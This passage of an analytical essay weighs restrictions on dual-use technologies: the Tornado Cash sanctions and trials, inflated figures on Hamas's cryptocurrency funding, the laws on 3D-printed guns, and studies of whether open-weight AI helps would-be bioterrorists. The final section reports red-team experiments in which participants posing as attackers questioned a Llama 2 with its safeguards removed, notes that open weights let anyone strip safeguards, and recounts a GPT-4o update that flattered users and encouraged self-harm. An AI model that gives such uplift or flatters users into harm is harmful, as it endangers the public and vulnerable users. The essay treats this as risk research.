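The Treasury's most quoted number was much weaker. It said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through Tornado Cash since 2019, but that was roughly the total ever deposited there. The analytics firm Elliptic put the proceeds of crime at a little over $1.5 billion, or about a fifth. Willett cited a similar share for mixers in general, with nearly a quarter of the money they received in 2022 tied to laundering. Both shares are probably too low, because analysts can only count crimes they know about. Still, by using the total,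 the Treasury treated everyone who wanted privacy as a launderer.

The six users who sued the Treasury give some idea of Tornado Cash's other users. Tyler Almeida had used the service to donate to Ukraine without attracting Russian hackers. Kevin Vitale began using it after someone connected his cryptocurrency to his home address. These plaintiffs are the main examples cited by opponents of the sanctions and were chosen to help win a lawsuit, so they don't show what a typical user was like. But their reasons were ordinary, and the sanctions barred all Americans from the service regardless of why they used it.

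In a later notice, the U.S. Treasury (2023) also accused the developers of tolerating Lazarus. It said that one of them, Roman Semenov, learned in April 2022 that Lazarus was sending money from the Ronin theft through the mixer, and that he and his co-founders added a check against the sanctions list, knowing it would be easy to evade. The check covered only the website, so a hacker could avoid it by using the pools directly.

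### The courts and the end of the sanctions

The Treasury relied on a 1977 law that lets the president block property in which a foreign person has an interest. Willett and his two colleagues ruled in November 2024 that the permanent contracts were not property, because property is something a person can own, and nobody could control these contracts or exclude anyone from them. Willett observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from taking their money out. He called the government's worries about laundering "undeniably legitimate" but left it to Congress to update the law. The users had also made a free speech claim, as Bernstein did over his encryption code, but they lost it in the lower court and did not appeal that ruling.

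The ruling is narrow. Lawyers at BCLP noted that many similar projects keep some control over their services, and the court's reasoning probably would not protect those. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Tornado Cash in March 2025 but kept Semenov on its list.

### When a developer answers for the users

Prosecutors brought separate cases against the developers. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to five years and four months in prison for money laundering in May 2024. In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

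Prosecutors want to retry Storm on the two undecided charges. They proposed October 2026, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group. Storm has asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on every count, arguing that the evidence was legally insufficient. Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted* describes the arguments over that request, including whether the case belongs in New York. In August, with the request still pending, Failla moved the second trial to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm still faces up to five years in prison on the first conviction.

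Punishing someone for publishing a program merely because criminals later used it would be guilt by association. The case against Storm and his partners goes further, since the government says they knew Lazarus was using the service, earned money from it and did too little to stop the group. The case is weakest on what they could have done. A better check on the website would have inconvenienced Lazarus without locking it out. The decision that mattered was giving up control of the underlying program in 2020, two years before the Ronin theft.

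Someone who throws away the key to escape responsibility arguably should not be excused for no longer having it. But applying this as a general rule would make anyone who publishes software that cannot be recalled liable for whatever strangers do with it. The law is clearer for mixers whose operators stay in charge, hold the customers' money and can refuse it. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that in September 2026 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran the older mixer Bitcoin Fog.

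### Where the hackers went next

The sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash at first. Chainalysis, another firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that deposits fell by about two thirds in the month after the announcement. This probably hurt Lazarus a little too, because it had fewer lawful users to hide among.

Lazarus then used Sinbad, a mixer that Elliptic judged to be a relaunch of Blender, which the Treasury had sanctioned in May 2022. American authorities seized Sinbad in November 2023, and a few months later Elliptic found Lazarus sending money through Tornado Cash again, although the sanctions on it were still in force. This return shows that the sanctions had not cut the hackers off, and suggests that Tornado Cash was useful to them, since they chose it over the remaining alternatives.

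Other substitutes have since grown. After North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they moved most of it through services that swap one cryptocurrency for another. *North Korea's Favorite Bitcoin Mixer Criticized for Not Blocking Stolen Funds* (Torpey, 2026) describes a Bitcoin mixing service whose operator was celebrating its growth on social media when an investigator replied that North Korea was its biggest user. The North Korean money came from a $387.5 million theft from the exchange Bitget in September 2026, allegedly by the country's hackers. Unlike the Tornado Cash pools, this service depends on a central coordinator, who could refuse particular coins.

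Sanctions on a mixer don't prevent the theft, so they can only reduce the amount the thieves cash out or make cashing out more expensive. Suppose that losing Tornado Cash had raised Lazarus's laundering costs by five percent of the $455 million. North Korea would have lost about $23 million, a real benefit but far less than $455 million, let alone $7 billion. Nobody outside the hackers' circle knows the true cost. Chainalysis estimates that the hackers stole about $660 million in 2023 and $1.34 billion in 2024, so the sanctions did not deter them.

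### The Hamas figures

On 10 October 2023, three days after Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Wall Street Journal ran an article headlined "Hamas Militants Behind Israel Attack Raised Millions in Crypto". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023), in *U.S. lawmakers are taking aim at digital assets' role*, traced the article's figures to two analytics firms. The figure of up to $93 million going to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that works with Hamas, came from Elliptic, and the figure of $41 million going to Hamas came from BitOK.

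A week later more than 100 members of Congress, led by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Roger Marshall, wrote to the Biden administration to ask what it was doing about the threat. According to Roberts (2023), in *The Wall Street Journal and Liz Warren double down*, they added the two figures together and wrote of "over $130 million" going to Hamas. Warren already had a bill to impose stricter checks on cryptocurrency, and she used the reports to argue for it, according to CoinDesk's *Media Reported Hamas Got Millions Via Crypto* (2023). The concern had some basis. FDD (2023), a Washington think tank that supported the letter, pointed out that Hamas had used cryptocurrency platforms since at least 2019.

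The firms then objected. Chainalysis warned on 18 October that recent estimates rested on "flawed analyses", The Block reported in *Chainalysis says some reports might be overestimating crypto's role in terrorist financing*. On 25 October Elliptic, the Journal's source, wrote that there was no evidence of fundraising on anything like this scale and that it had told the reporters and Warren's staff this. It said the most prominent public campaign, run by the pro-Hamas outlet Gaza Now, had raised only $21,000 since the attack.

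Elliptic bore some of the blame. CoinDesk found that one of the Journal's reporters answered the criticism by citing a July post in which Elliptic described Israel's seizure of wallets "worth $94 million linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad". A hurried reader could easily take that to mean that the group had raised $94 million. The Journal did not respond to the objection at first, which Roberts thought unprofessional, but it later changed the article. The German broadcaster DW added a note to its own story. According to The Rage, Brian Nelson, the Treasury official responsible for terrorism and financial intelligence, told a congressional hearing that the published sums were inaccurate.

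### How a money changer's turnover became Hamas's income

The mistake is easy to make, and it goes like this:

1. Investigators identify a wallet that belongs to a terrorist group.
2. The blockchain shows that this wallet has exchanged money with a second one.
3. The second wallet belongs to a business, such as a currency exchange or a hawala, an informal network for sending money abroad. Investigators correctly describe it as linked to the group.
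4. Someone adds up all the money the business has ever received, from all of its customers.
5. A reporter or politician describes the total as money the group raised.

Chainalysis gave an example in which a suspected service provider had handled $82 million, of which only about $450,000 had come from a wallet tied to terrorism. Treating the whole amount as terrorist money overstates the terrorist share about 180 times. Turnover also counts the same money repeatedly, since a dollar that passes through an exchange ten times adds ten dollars to the total.

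The Treasury's $7 billion for Tornado Cash involved the same error, but what remained after the correction was very different.

| Public figure | What it counted | Amount tied to the feared group |
|---|---|---|
| $7 billion laundered through Tornado Cash | Roughly all deposits since 2019 | More than $455 million, from Lazarus |
| $82 million in Chainalysis's example | Everything one service provider handled | About $450,000 |
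| Over $130 million for Hamas and Islamic Jihad | Totals that included service providers' other customers | Unknown, but Elliptic saw no evidence of anything close |

Small figures can mislead as well. The $450,000 covers only a wallet that Chainalysis had already identified, so the true amount could be larger. The $21,000 is what one campaign raised in under three weeks, and critics who quote it as everything Hamas ever received in cryptocurrency make the same kind of mistake as the Journal, except that they understate the total. It also matters who owns the business. Levin (2023), a co-founder of Chainalysis, told Congress in *Crypto Crime in Context* that investigators must find out whether a company merely serves the group or controls its wallet. If Hamas owned the exchange, counting much of its turnover would be more reasonable.

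Chainalysis and Elliptic sell tracing tools to governments and cryptocurrency companies, so they benefit when people believe tracing works. I still trust them on this point over the Journal's first version, because the error is arithmetic and Elliptic was correcting a misreading of its own data.

### What Hamas lived on

Even on the uncorrected numbers, cryptocurrency would not have been Hamas's main source of income. The $41 million covered nearly two years, a little over $20 million a year. The State Department had estimated that Iran gave Hamas and other Palestinian armed groups up to $100 million a year combined. Hamas also taxed businesses and imports in Gaza, which it governed. In 2022 the Treasury valued its foreign investments at more than $500 million. Chainalysis said that terrorist groups mostly move money through banks, hawalas and shell companies. The Block's *Elliptic says scale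 of crypto-based terrorism funding is being misrepresented* (2023) quotes Elliptic as saying that the cryptocurrency sums "remain tiny compared to other funding sources".

For Hamas, u was small, and s was probably close to one because Hamas had Iran's support and a tax system. A rule that prevented any use of cryptocurrency by Hamas would have made little difference to what it could spend on an attack. Warren's bill would have required even the makers of wallet software to check their customers' identities as banks do. Much of that burden would have fallen on lawful users, and Congress did not pass the bill.

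Narrower measures worked better. In 2020 the Justice Department seized millions of dollars from fundraising campaigns by Hamas's military wing and the Islamic State, and Israel later seized more. In April 2023 Hamas announced that it would stop taking cryptocurrency donations because governments were finding and prosecuting the donors, though Levin did not take the group at its word. The company behind the digital dollar Tether froze $9,000 of the $21,000 that Gaza Now raised after the attack, and an exchange froze another $2,000, bringing the total to just over half, according to TradingView's *'No evidence' Hamas is raising crypto donations by the millions*.

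These successes depended on investigators tracing payments, which mixers are designed to prevent. The reassuring evidence about Hamas therefore does not necessarily apply to Tornado Cash, and a Hamas campaign that used mixers well would have been harder to stop. The day after Chainalysis published its warning, the Treasury's financial crimes office proposed that banks and exchanges report payments involving foreign mixers, citing Hamas and North Korea among its reasons. It had years of evidence about North Korea, but for Hamas it could show only some use of mixers and nothing to suggest that money sent through them had funded the attack.

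## 3D-printed guns

In May 2013, Defense Distributed, a Texas group led by a law student named Cody Wilson, published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number that almost anyone with a 3D printer could make. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in two days. The American government could not recall those copies, just as nobody can change or remove the Tornado Cash pools.

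### The Liberator and the export rules

On 8 May 2013 the State Department asked Wilson to take the files down, relying on the same export controls it had used against encryption in the 1990s. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2016), the department reasoned that the files might be technical data about weapons on the Munitions List, that posting them where foreigners could download them counted as exporting them, and that exports required approval in advance. Wilson complied, but The Pirate Bay and other sites kept sharing copies. Federal law let Americans make such a gun for their own use, so the dispute was about foreigners' access to the files.

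In court, the department warned that foreign terrorists and guerrillas could use the files to arm themselves and that a plastic pistol might get past metal detectors. The judges accepted its interest in keeping such data from "all manner of enemies of this country". The warning about terrorists arming themselves was weak in 2013, because a group that could already get rifles had little use for a single-shot plastic pistol, which Popular Science's *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren't Free Speech, Court Rules* judged "not, by any metric, a good gun". The warning about metal detectors was stronger, because an ordinary pistol could not get past them.

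The department took nearly two years to decide whether the files needed a licence, and it acted only after Wilson sued, according to EFF, a digital rights group that backed him in court. It ruled that most of them did. A Texas judge refused to suspend the rules during the lawsuit, and the appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one. Without deciding whether the rules violated free speech, the majority reasoned that Wilson could still publish later if he won, whereas anything he published in the meantime would stay online even if he lost. That is a good argument for holding back new files, but it did not apply to the Liberator, which was already out of anyone's control.

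The government then changed its mind and settled. In *Defense Distributed Litigation*, Blackman, one of Wilson's lawyers, dates the settlement to 28 June 2018 and the State Department's letter approving the release of the files to 27 July. The files were online for only a few days before several states sued and Judge Robert Lasnik, in Seattle, blocked the release. His *Order Invalidating Temporary Modification and Letter* (2019) struck down the approval, mainly because the department had not explained why files it had called a security risk in 2015 no longer posed one.

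In January 2020 the administration moved control of most non-military guns to the Commerce Department, as the Clinton administration had done with encryption. Commerce still required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files online. States won another order blocking the change, but an appeals court lifted it in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such a transfer. After eight years, Wilson's group could share its files with most Americans but not freely with the rest of the world. This was roughly what the State Department had wanted in 2013.

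New Jersey went further in November 2018, making it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who was not a licensed manufacturer. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge. The judges ruled that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not code that is purely functional, and that the group had not shown that its files expressed anything. The group has asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, and New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November 2026, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026).

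### Halle and the extremist cases

The attack that people most often associate with printed guns took place in Halle, Germany, on 9 October 2019. Stephan Balliet, a far-right extremist, tried to shoot his way into a synagogue on Yom Kippur. The door held, and he then killed a passer-by and a man in a kebab shop. He had made his guns himself, largely of metal, and had printed parts for some of them. None was an all-plastic gun like the Liberator. His submachine gun jammed repeatedly, which saved several people, and he complained on his livestream that he had shown how poor improvised weapons were.

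The 2019 Halle attack is weak evidence about 3D printing because the attacker's submachine gun followed a metal design older than home 3D printers, and its printed parts did not make it reliable. The attack did show that a man in a country with strict gun laws could arm himself at home without a seller who might have reported him. The teenage killer in Munich three years earlier had to find a seller on a hidden forum.

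In *The Future is Now* (2022), Rajan Basra, who studies extremism at King's College London, counted at least nine cases since 2019 in which extremists, terrorists or paramilitaries in Europe and Australia had made or tried to make printed guns. The cases came from five countries, and the far right accounted for all but one, according to HSToday. Nine cases in about three years is a small number, and it includes failed attempts, but it leaves out any guns the police never found.

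Later counts are higher, but they measure different things.

| Count | Period | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cases | 2019 to mid-2022 | Extremists and paramilitaries in Europe and Australia who made or tried to make printed guns |
| 186 cases | Up to the study's publication in 2024 | Press and police reports of printed guns or parts worldwide, whatever the motive |
| 238 arrests | 2013 to June 2023 | Arrests connected with printed guns in North America (166), Europe (48) and Oceania (24) |
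| At least 80 cases | 2018 to August 2025 | Young people involved with printed guns worldwide, some of them linked to the far right |

The second row comes from a study summarised by Aysha M. (2024) in *The 3D Printed Gun*, which found a sharp rise since 2021. The arrests come from Daily Excelsior's *3D-printed guns, like one allegedly used to kill a healthcare CEO*, and the cases of young people come from a study by GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. All of these counts depend on what police announce and journalists choose to report, so part of the rise may come from growing attention. Most of the people counted were not terrorists. In Britain, three men received a combined 37 years in prison in 2023 for trying to supply printed guns to criminals, according to The Conversation's *Gun control is dead and we killed it*.

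Jihadists, the terrorists officials had most reason to worry about in 2013, have shown less interest in 3D-printed guns than the far right has. According to GNET, Basra suggests that far-right ideology puts more emphasis on stockpiling weapons. But the United Nations reported in July 2024 that al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, was experimenting with printing weapons and drone parts, according to GNET (2026). Al-Shabaab already controls territory and has rifles, so the drone parts may matter more to it than the guns.

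Armed groups made guns long before anyone could print them. *CTRL, HATE, PRINT* (2023), from the ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, lists crude pistols made by Greek Cypriot fighters in the 1950s, many types of gun made by the Provisional IRA, and a submachine gun made by loyalist paramilitaries in Northern Ireland. In July 2022 a lone gunman killed Shinzo Abe, the former Japanese prime minister, with a homemade gun built without a 3D printer. Even in Japan, a determined person had alternatives to printing, but most of them took more skill or more helpers than printing does.

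### Better designs and the war in Myanmar

Early printed pistols mostly fired one shot or a few. *3D-Printed Firearms and Terrorism* distinguishes them from hybrid guns, which combine printed parts with ordinary materials and are much more usable. The best-known hybrid, the FGC-9, appeared in 2020. Its designer, Jacob Duygu, lived in Germany and resented Europe's strict gun laws. The gun's name is an obscene dismissal of gun control. *The Growing Threat of 3D-Printed Firearms in Far Right Networks* (Center for the Study of Organized Hate, 2025) calls it the most widely used printed gun. Police in Finland arrested neo-Nazis who had been making FGC-9s.

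Rebels in Myanmar made the same gun after the army seized power in February 2021. GNET describes one of the first known uses of printed weapons by rebels on a battlefield, and reports that security forces seized 11 printed guns in a single arrest. The guns looked well made, though the rebels had probably built them in difficult conditions.

These fighters give the gun's defenders their own central case, the citizen resisting a military government. It should be tested the same way as the neo-Nazi case, by asking whether the files made a difference. There is a strong case that they did in Myanmar, where civilians had almost no legal way to buy a gun and a printed one could be their only weapon. But this is little evidence about whether a hobbyist in Texas needs the files, and it cannot show that they did more good than harm worldwide.

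The State Department's warning about printable guns was weak in 2013 but had become stronger by 2022. The department was right that the guns would spread abroad and that some violent people would want them, but it had the wrong people in mind. The main users turned out to be far-right extremists, ordinary criminals and rebels against a dictatorship. American export rules were also a poor remedy. They could delay an American publisher, but the most important later design came from a man in Germany trying to get round European law.

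### Printed guns and kits in the United States

American politicians usually discuss printed guns together with "ghost guns", which are guns without the serial numbers police use to find a gun's first buyer. For years, most ghost guns came from kits of nearly finished parts that buyers completed at home. Until 2022, sellers generally did not treat these kits as guns, so buyers could avoid a background check.

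Police reported to federal authorities that they had recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017 and almost 27,500 in 2023, according to Lieb (2026), in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, an Associated Press report. The Justice Department's figures did not include a separate count of 3D-printed guns. Quoting 27,500 as the number of printed guns would repeat the mistake about Hamas's cryptocurrency, in which the total for a broad category was treated as the total for the feared part of it. Police also learned to recognise and report privately made guns during those years, which probably accounts for some of the rise.

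There is less data on printed guns alone. Everytown, a gun-control group, found that recoveries of these guns rose by 1,000 percent between 2020 and 2024. *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan and Everytown for Gun Safety Announce Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says the finding rests on data from twenty cities. An increase of 1,000 percent could mean a rise from 3 guns to 33 or from 300 to 3,300. The figure is good evidence of fast growth, but it does not show how large the problem is.

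Bauer-Kahan's main example has a similar weakness. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of her bill on 3D printers, quotes her account of a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 firearms. But 150 of the guns had obliterated serial numbers, which means they once had serial numbers, so most of the guns probably came from factories. The analysis also describes raids that fit her argument better. In San Jose, police found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns in a teenager's bedroom. In Santa Clara County, a man on probation for domestic violence had a printer running in a closet and 35 devices for converting guns to automatic fire.

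### The killing of Brian Thompson

On 4 December 2024 a gunman killed Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, on a Manhattan street. Police say he probably used a 3D-printed gun. New York prosecutors charged Luigi Mangione with murder as an act of terrorism, but a judge threw out the terrorism counts in September 2025.

The killing made printed guns famous, but it is a poor measure of what they add. An American adult with no disqualifying record can usually buy a pistol from a dealer after a background check, and Mangione had no known conviction that would have stopped him. A printed gun would have given the killer anonymity rather than a weapon he could not otherwise get. Even so, someone at a McDonald's in Pennsylvania recognised the suspect from photographs five days later.

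### How the risk differs from place to place

The committee's analysis cites an estimate of 434 million guns in civilian hands in the United States, more than one per person. A criminal can steal a gun, buy one illegally or have a friend buy one. So the share of the harm that would happen anyway, s in the formula, is close to one for most American adults, though it is lower for a fourteen-year-old with no criminal contacts.

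Ordinary shops do not sell the devices that turn a pistol into a machine gun, and U.S. federal law bans nearly all civilians from having new ones. A printed one gives a pistol firepower that a legal pistol lacks, so these devices may be the strongest reason for Americans to worry about 3D printers.

Other countries start from a different position.

| Country | Getting a gun without a printer | What printing probably adds |
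|---|---|---|
| United States | Easy for most adults, harder for minors and people with felony convictions | Anonymity for most users, access for some minors, and illegal conversion parts |
| Canada | Buyers need a licence, and the government froze handgun sales in 2022 | A good deal for people without access to smuggled American guns |
| Britain | The law has banned nearly all private handguns since the late 1990s | A good deal for people without criminal contacts |
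| Germany | Buyers need a licence, a recognised reason and a clean record | Similar to Britain, though hunters and sport shooters own many legal guns |
| Myanmar, after the coup | Civilians had almost no legal access | A great deal for rebels with few other weapons |

Arrests fit this pattern. According to the Daily Excelsior article, the United States accounted for 36 percent of the world's arrests over printed guns in 2023, Canada for 34 percent, Britain for 10 percent and Australia for 8 percent. Canada has about an eighth of the American population, so its arrest rate per person was about eight times as high. Australia's was nearly three times the American rate, and Britain's was slightly above it. These rates partly reflect the law. Printing a gun for personal use is a crime in the other three countries but legal in much of the United States, so Americans who do it may never be arrested.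 But people who can buy a better gun in a shop also have less reason to print one.

A restriction that would be pointless in Texas could therefore be sensible in Britain. But the files cross borders easily, so each country has to rely mostly on its own laws about making and possessing guns, and a country with strict laws bears more of the risk from files published where guns are plentiful.

### The Supreme Court and gun kits

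Kits are easier to regulate than files because someone has to sell them. In 2022 the federal firearms bureau, the ATF, ruled that many kits counted as firearms, which required sellers to get licences, add serial numbers and run background checks. Manufacturers and gun owners sued, but the Supreme Court upheld the rule seven to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* in March 2025. Farrar, in *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, quotes the Court's reasoning that the word "weapon" can describe "unfinished objects when their intended function is clear". The justices did not say that the rule covered every possible kit, and they had no reason to decide whether a computer file could be a firearm.

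California offers some evidence that rules on kits work. It tightened its own law in 2022, and the governor's office says police recovered 37 percent fewer ghost guns in crimes in 2025 than in 2021, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 10-Bill Gun Safety Package, Citing State's No. 1 Ranking* (2026). Gun crime in general also fell over those years, so the rules cannot account for the whole drop. Some people who would once have bought a kit have probably turned to printers, which would help explain why printed guns became more common while ghost guns as a whole became rarer. If so, printed guns replaced only some of the kit guns that the rules prevented.

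### Laws on printers and files

About a third of American states restrict homemade guns. Lieb reports that, by Everytown's count, eleven states generally prohibit printed guns and six require serial numbers on them. In 2026 several states added bans, and two passed laws about the printers.

Colorado's law, signed in May, makes it a crime to manufacture guns and certain components with a 3D printer or a computer-controlled milling machine. Early drafts also banned sharing the files, but legislators removed that part, according to The Firearm Blog's *Colorado Governor Signs Ban on 3D-Printed Firearms Into Law*. Washington State's law does restrict files. It forbids private individuals to possess digital instructions for gun components, according to NRA-ILA (2026), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association and an opponent of the law. Virginia banned making, selling and possessing ghost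 guns, whatever their origin.

New York became the first state to require blocking technology in 3D printers when Governor Kathy Hochul signed its budget in May. Software would compare each design with a library of gun parts and refuse to print a close match. A working group must first recommend standards, and the requirement would start in about 2029, or later if the group finds the technology is not ready. The law also makes it a misdemeanour to distribute gun files unless the sender reasonably believes the recipient will not use them illegally. EFF welcomed that exception and the removal of an earlier felony penalty, but warned that the exception may not protect someone who merely possesses a file and intends to share it. This could leave journalists and researchers unprotected.

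California's law started out stricter. The version that the Senate committee examined in June would have banned the sale of printers without blocking technology from December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the technology in order to make guns. Legislators then removed the crime and made everything else depend on ASTM International, a private standards organisation. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the ban can take effect only if ASTM publishes a standard showing that blocking is feasible. The state would then have two years to write rules, and the ban would begin a year later. If ASTM published the standard just before the July 2029 deadline, the ban could begin in 2032. If there is no standard by the deadline, the state can stop looking for one. Stevenson (2026), writing for the printing trade in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*,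 expects this outcome because he thinks reliable detection is impossible.

Stevenson argues that gun parts often have the same shapes as harmless objects, and that designers would simply disguise them. Rory Mir of EFF makes a similar point about pipes and an S-shaped wall hook that might resemble a conversion device. Bill Decker, who heads the Association of 3D Printing, told Lieb that his group supported the New York and California measures but that "it's not going to work". Supporters reply that software for comparing shapes already exists. Julian Chultarsky, whose company makes such software, calls it mature, though he would benefit from a law that required it. Finding an exact copy of a known file is fairly easy, but recognising a deliberately altered one is much harder. Neither side has published a test in which people tried to evade a working system.

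Here too, a low base rate can mean that most of what gets flagged is harmless. Suppose that 10 of every million print jobs are gun parts, and that the software blocks 9 of the 10 but also wrongly blocks one in a thousand of the others. It would stop 9 gun parts and about 1,000 harmless objects. Wrongly refusing 1,000 print jobs is a much smaller injustice than wrongly flagging 1,000 people to the police, as long as the printer reports nothing. If the software sends every design to a company's servers, as Mir fears, it would harm lawful users much more, because inventors and artists would be handing over private work. EFF also expects manufacturers to use the locks to tie customers to their own software.

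The National Rifle Association overstates its case when it argues that a printer law would affect only law-abiding people. Many people use whatever settings come with the machine, as supporters of key escrow could have pointed out, and a curious teenager may give up when the printer blocks the job. Farrar describes the case for printer laws in terms of this kind of friction. Yet more than 3 million printers are already in use worldwide, anyone with some skill could replace the software, and a buyer could get a printer in another state. A printer law might therefore have a respectable e for impulsive beginners and a very low one for gangs and committed extremists.

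Even that benefit would be worth having only if detection were reasonably accurate, so California's decision to wait for evidence that detection works is more defensible than Stevenson's mockery suggests. But detection is unlikely to have much effect on the state's gun crime as a whole, since 42 percent of the guns that police recovered and traced there in 2025 came from dealers in other states.

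## Open-weight AI and biological weapons: what the studies found

Criminals already use AI models for scams and fake sexual images, but the main argument against releasing the weights of powerful models is that a terrorist could learn from a chatbot how to make a biological weapon. Such a weapon could kill millions of people, far more than a printed gun could.

### Why the bioterrorist became the central case

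A contagious disease could do more harm than almost anything else a small group might make, because it spreads without further effort from the attacker. Defence is also much more expensive than attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study for the RAND Corporation, cites estimates that a university laboratory could recreate a dangerous virus for as little as $100,000, while a vaccine against it could cost more than $1 billion. The lower figure is for a laboratory that already has its equipment and staff, which most terrorists lack. Still, H, the harm in the formula for judging a restriction, could be enormous even if an attack is very unlikely, and the absence of such an attack so far is weak evidence that the danger is small.

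Open release also takes away the controls that a company keeps over a closed model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that the owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, and developers can at best make this laborious.

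Lawful users also benefit from this freedom. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that people can adapt open models to languages that large companies neglect, run them without sending private data to anyone, and examine them for faults. They suggest that these benefits may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The dispute is therefore mostly about the most capable models.

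The risk of bioterrorism is a good reason to keep a model's weights closed only if two things are true. The model must help an attacker more than the internet and other existing tools do (its marginal risk), and a closed model must help the attacker less than an open one. Most of the experiments test only one of these claims.

### What Aum Shinrikyo's failure shows

Both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The cult had also tried biological weapons. It had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work, but investigators have not linked any deaths to its biological attacks.

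People who worry about AI say the Aum Shinrikyo cult had nearly everything it needed for a biological attack except knowledge. Mouton and colleagues write that the cult's attack failed because its members did not understand the bacterium they were using, and they mention the concern that AI could fill such gaps.

Sceptics reply that few terrorists will ever have Aum's resources, and that Aum failed even with them. They think the hard part is getting equipment and controlled materials and then carrying out long procedures without mistakes, so a chatbot's explanations would remove only one obstacle among many.

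Aum's history fits both accounts, because one failure cannot show which obstacle was decisive. It does suggest that a capable chatbot would most help a group that already has money, premises and some trained people but is stuck on particular problems. Aum's use of nerve gas shows that such a group may find a substitute for a biological weapon, though nerve gas does not spread from person to person.

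### The first experiments, 2023 and 2024

In the earliest experiment on open weights, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked whether publishing the weights of later models would put pandemic viruses within many people's reach. Seventeen people, from complete beginners to graduate students in biology, posed as bioterrorists and spent one to three hours asking two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, how to obtain a dangerous virus. The version Meta had released refused almost every openly malicious request, while the other, which had no safeguards, nearly always tried to help.

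The researchers compared the chat records with a private checklist of the information an attacker would need. Nobody obtained all of it, although one participant came very close. The model also invented facts and references, which wasted a lot of the participants' time.

Critics objected that the experiment had no group working with the internet alone. This is a serious gap, because the researchers said that online sources and scientific papers already held enough information to work out several routes to the virus. The experiment showed that Meta's safeguards made a difference while they were in place, but it could not show that the model helped anyone more than a search engine would have.

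Gopal and colleagues had anticipated the objection, replying that they had never claimed the information was unavailable elsewhere. They argued that people use chatbots for things they could look up because it is quicker and easier, and that ease affects what people try to do. That is plausible, but a control group could have tested it. If ease matters, people limited to a search engine should have made less progress in three hours.

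RAND's study did include a control group. Mouton and colleagues formed 15 teams of three researchers and gave each team a role, such as a doomsday cult seeking global catastrophe or a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region. The four control teams had only the internet, while the other 11 also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

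Four experts in biology and four in security then gave each plan two scores from 1 to 9, one for whether its biology would work and one for whether its logistics would. RAND combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a plan that scored 9 for logistics and 1 for biology would get 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. This is sensible because an attack needs both to work.

The teams with chatbots did not write significantly better plans. The chatbots gave some troubling answers, but these mostly repeated what was already on the internet. The researchers concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the chatbots of the time could help with. They had not measured by how much, so they could not say how soon a better model might change the result.

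The study had only four teams in its control group, so it could have detected nothing but a very large effect. Mouton's group thought that differences between the teams probably mattered more than whether a team had a chatbot. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Matthew Walsh (2024) warned readers not to treat RAND's findings, or those of another experiment from the same period, as conclusive, and saw the studies mainly as a guide to better research. His caution seems right, because RAND's result was good evidence against the claim that the chatbots of 2023 had made biological attacks easy to plan, but weak evidence about smaller effects or later models.

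### Expert-level scores in 2025

By 2025 the models had improved greatly on written tests. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of specialists on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. This was more worrying than a high score on textbook questions, because troubleshooting takes practical know-how that people usually learn by working beside someone experienced. The lack of that know-how was supposed to stop a terrorist with a search engine.

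However, the test had no human users. Experts wrote the questions in technical language, and the model answered them directly. A beginner in a laboratory may not know what has gone wrong, what to ask, or whether the answer is any good.

Some companies tried to test this with people. In 2025 Anthropic gave non-experts a version of its model without the usual safeguards and compared them with people who had only the internet. The tasks stood in for steps towards getting a biological weapon, and Bengio's group describes the model's help as substantial. Trials in this period were often tiny, and some had ten participants or fewer.

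Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's danger threshold. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 Thinking models, and Google DeepMind did so with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. None of the companies said it had proof that its model could help a beginner make a weapon, but acting on uncertainty is reasonable when a mistake could do so much harm. Their main precaution was to filter users' questions and the models' answers, but someone who runs an open model on their own computers can leave the filters out.

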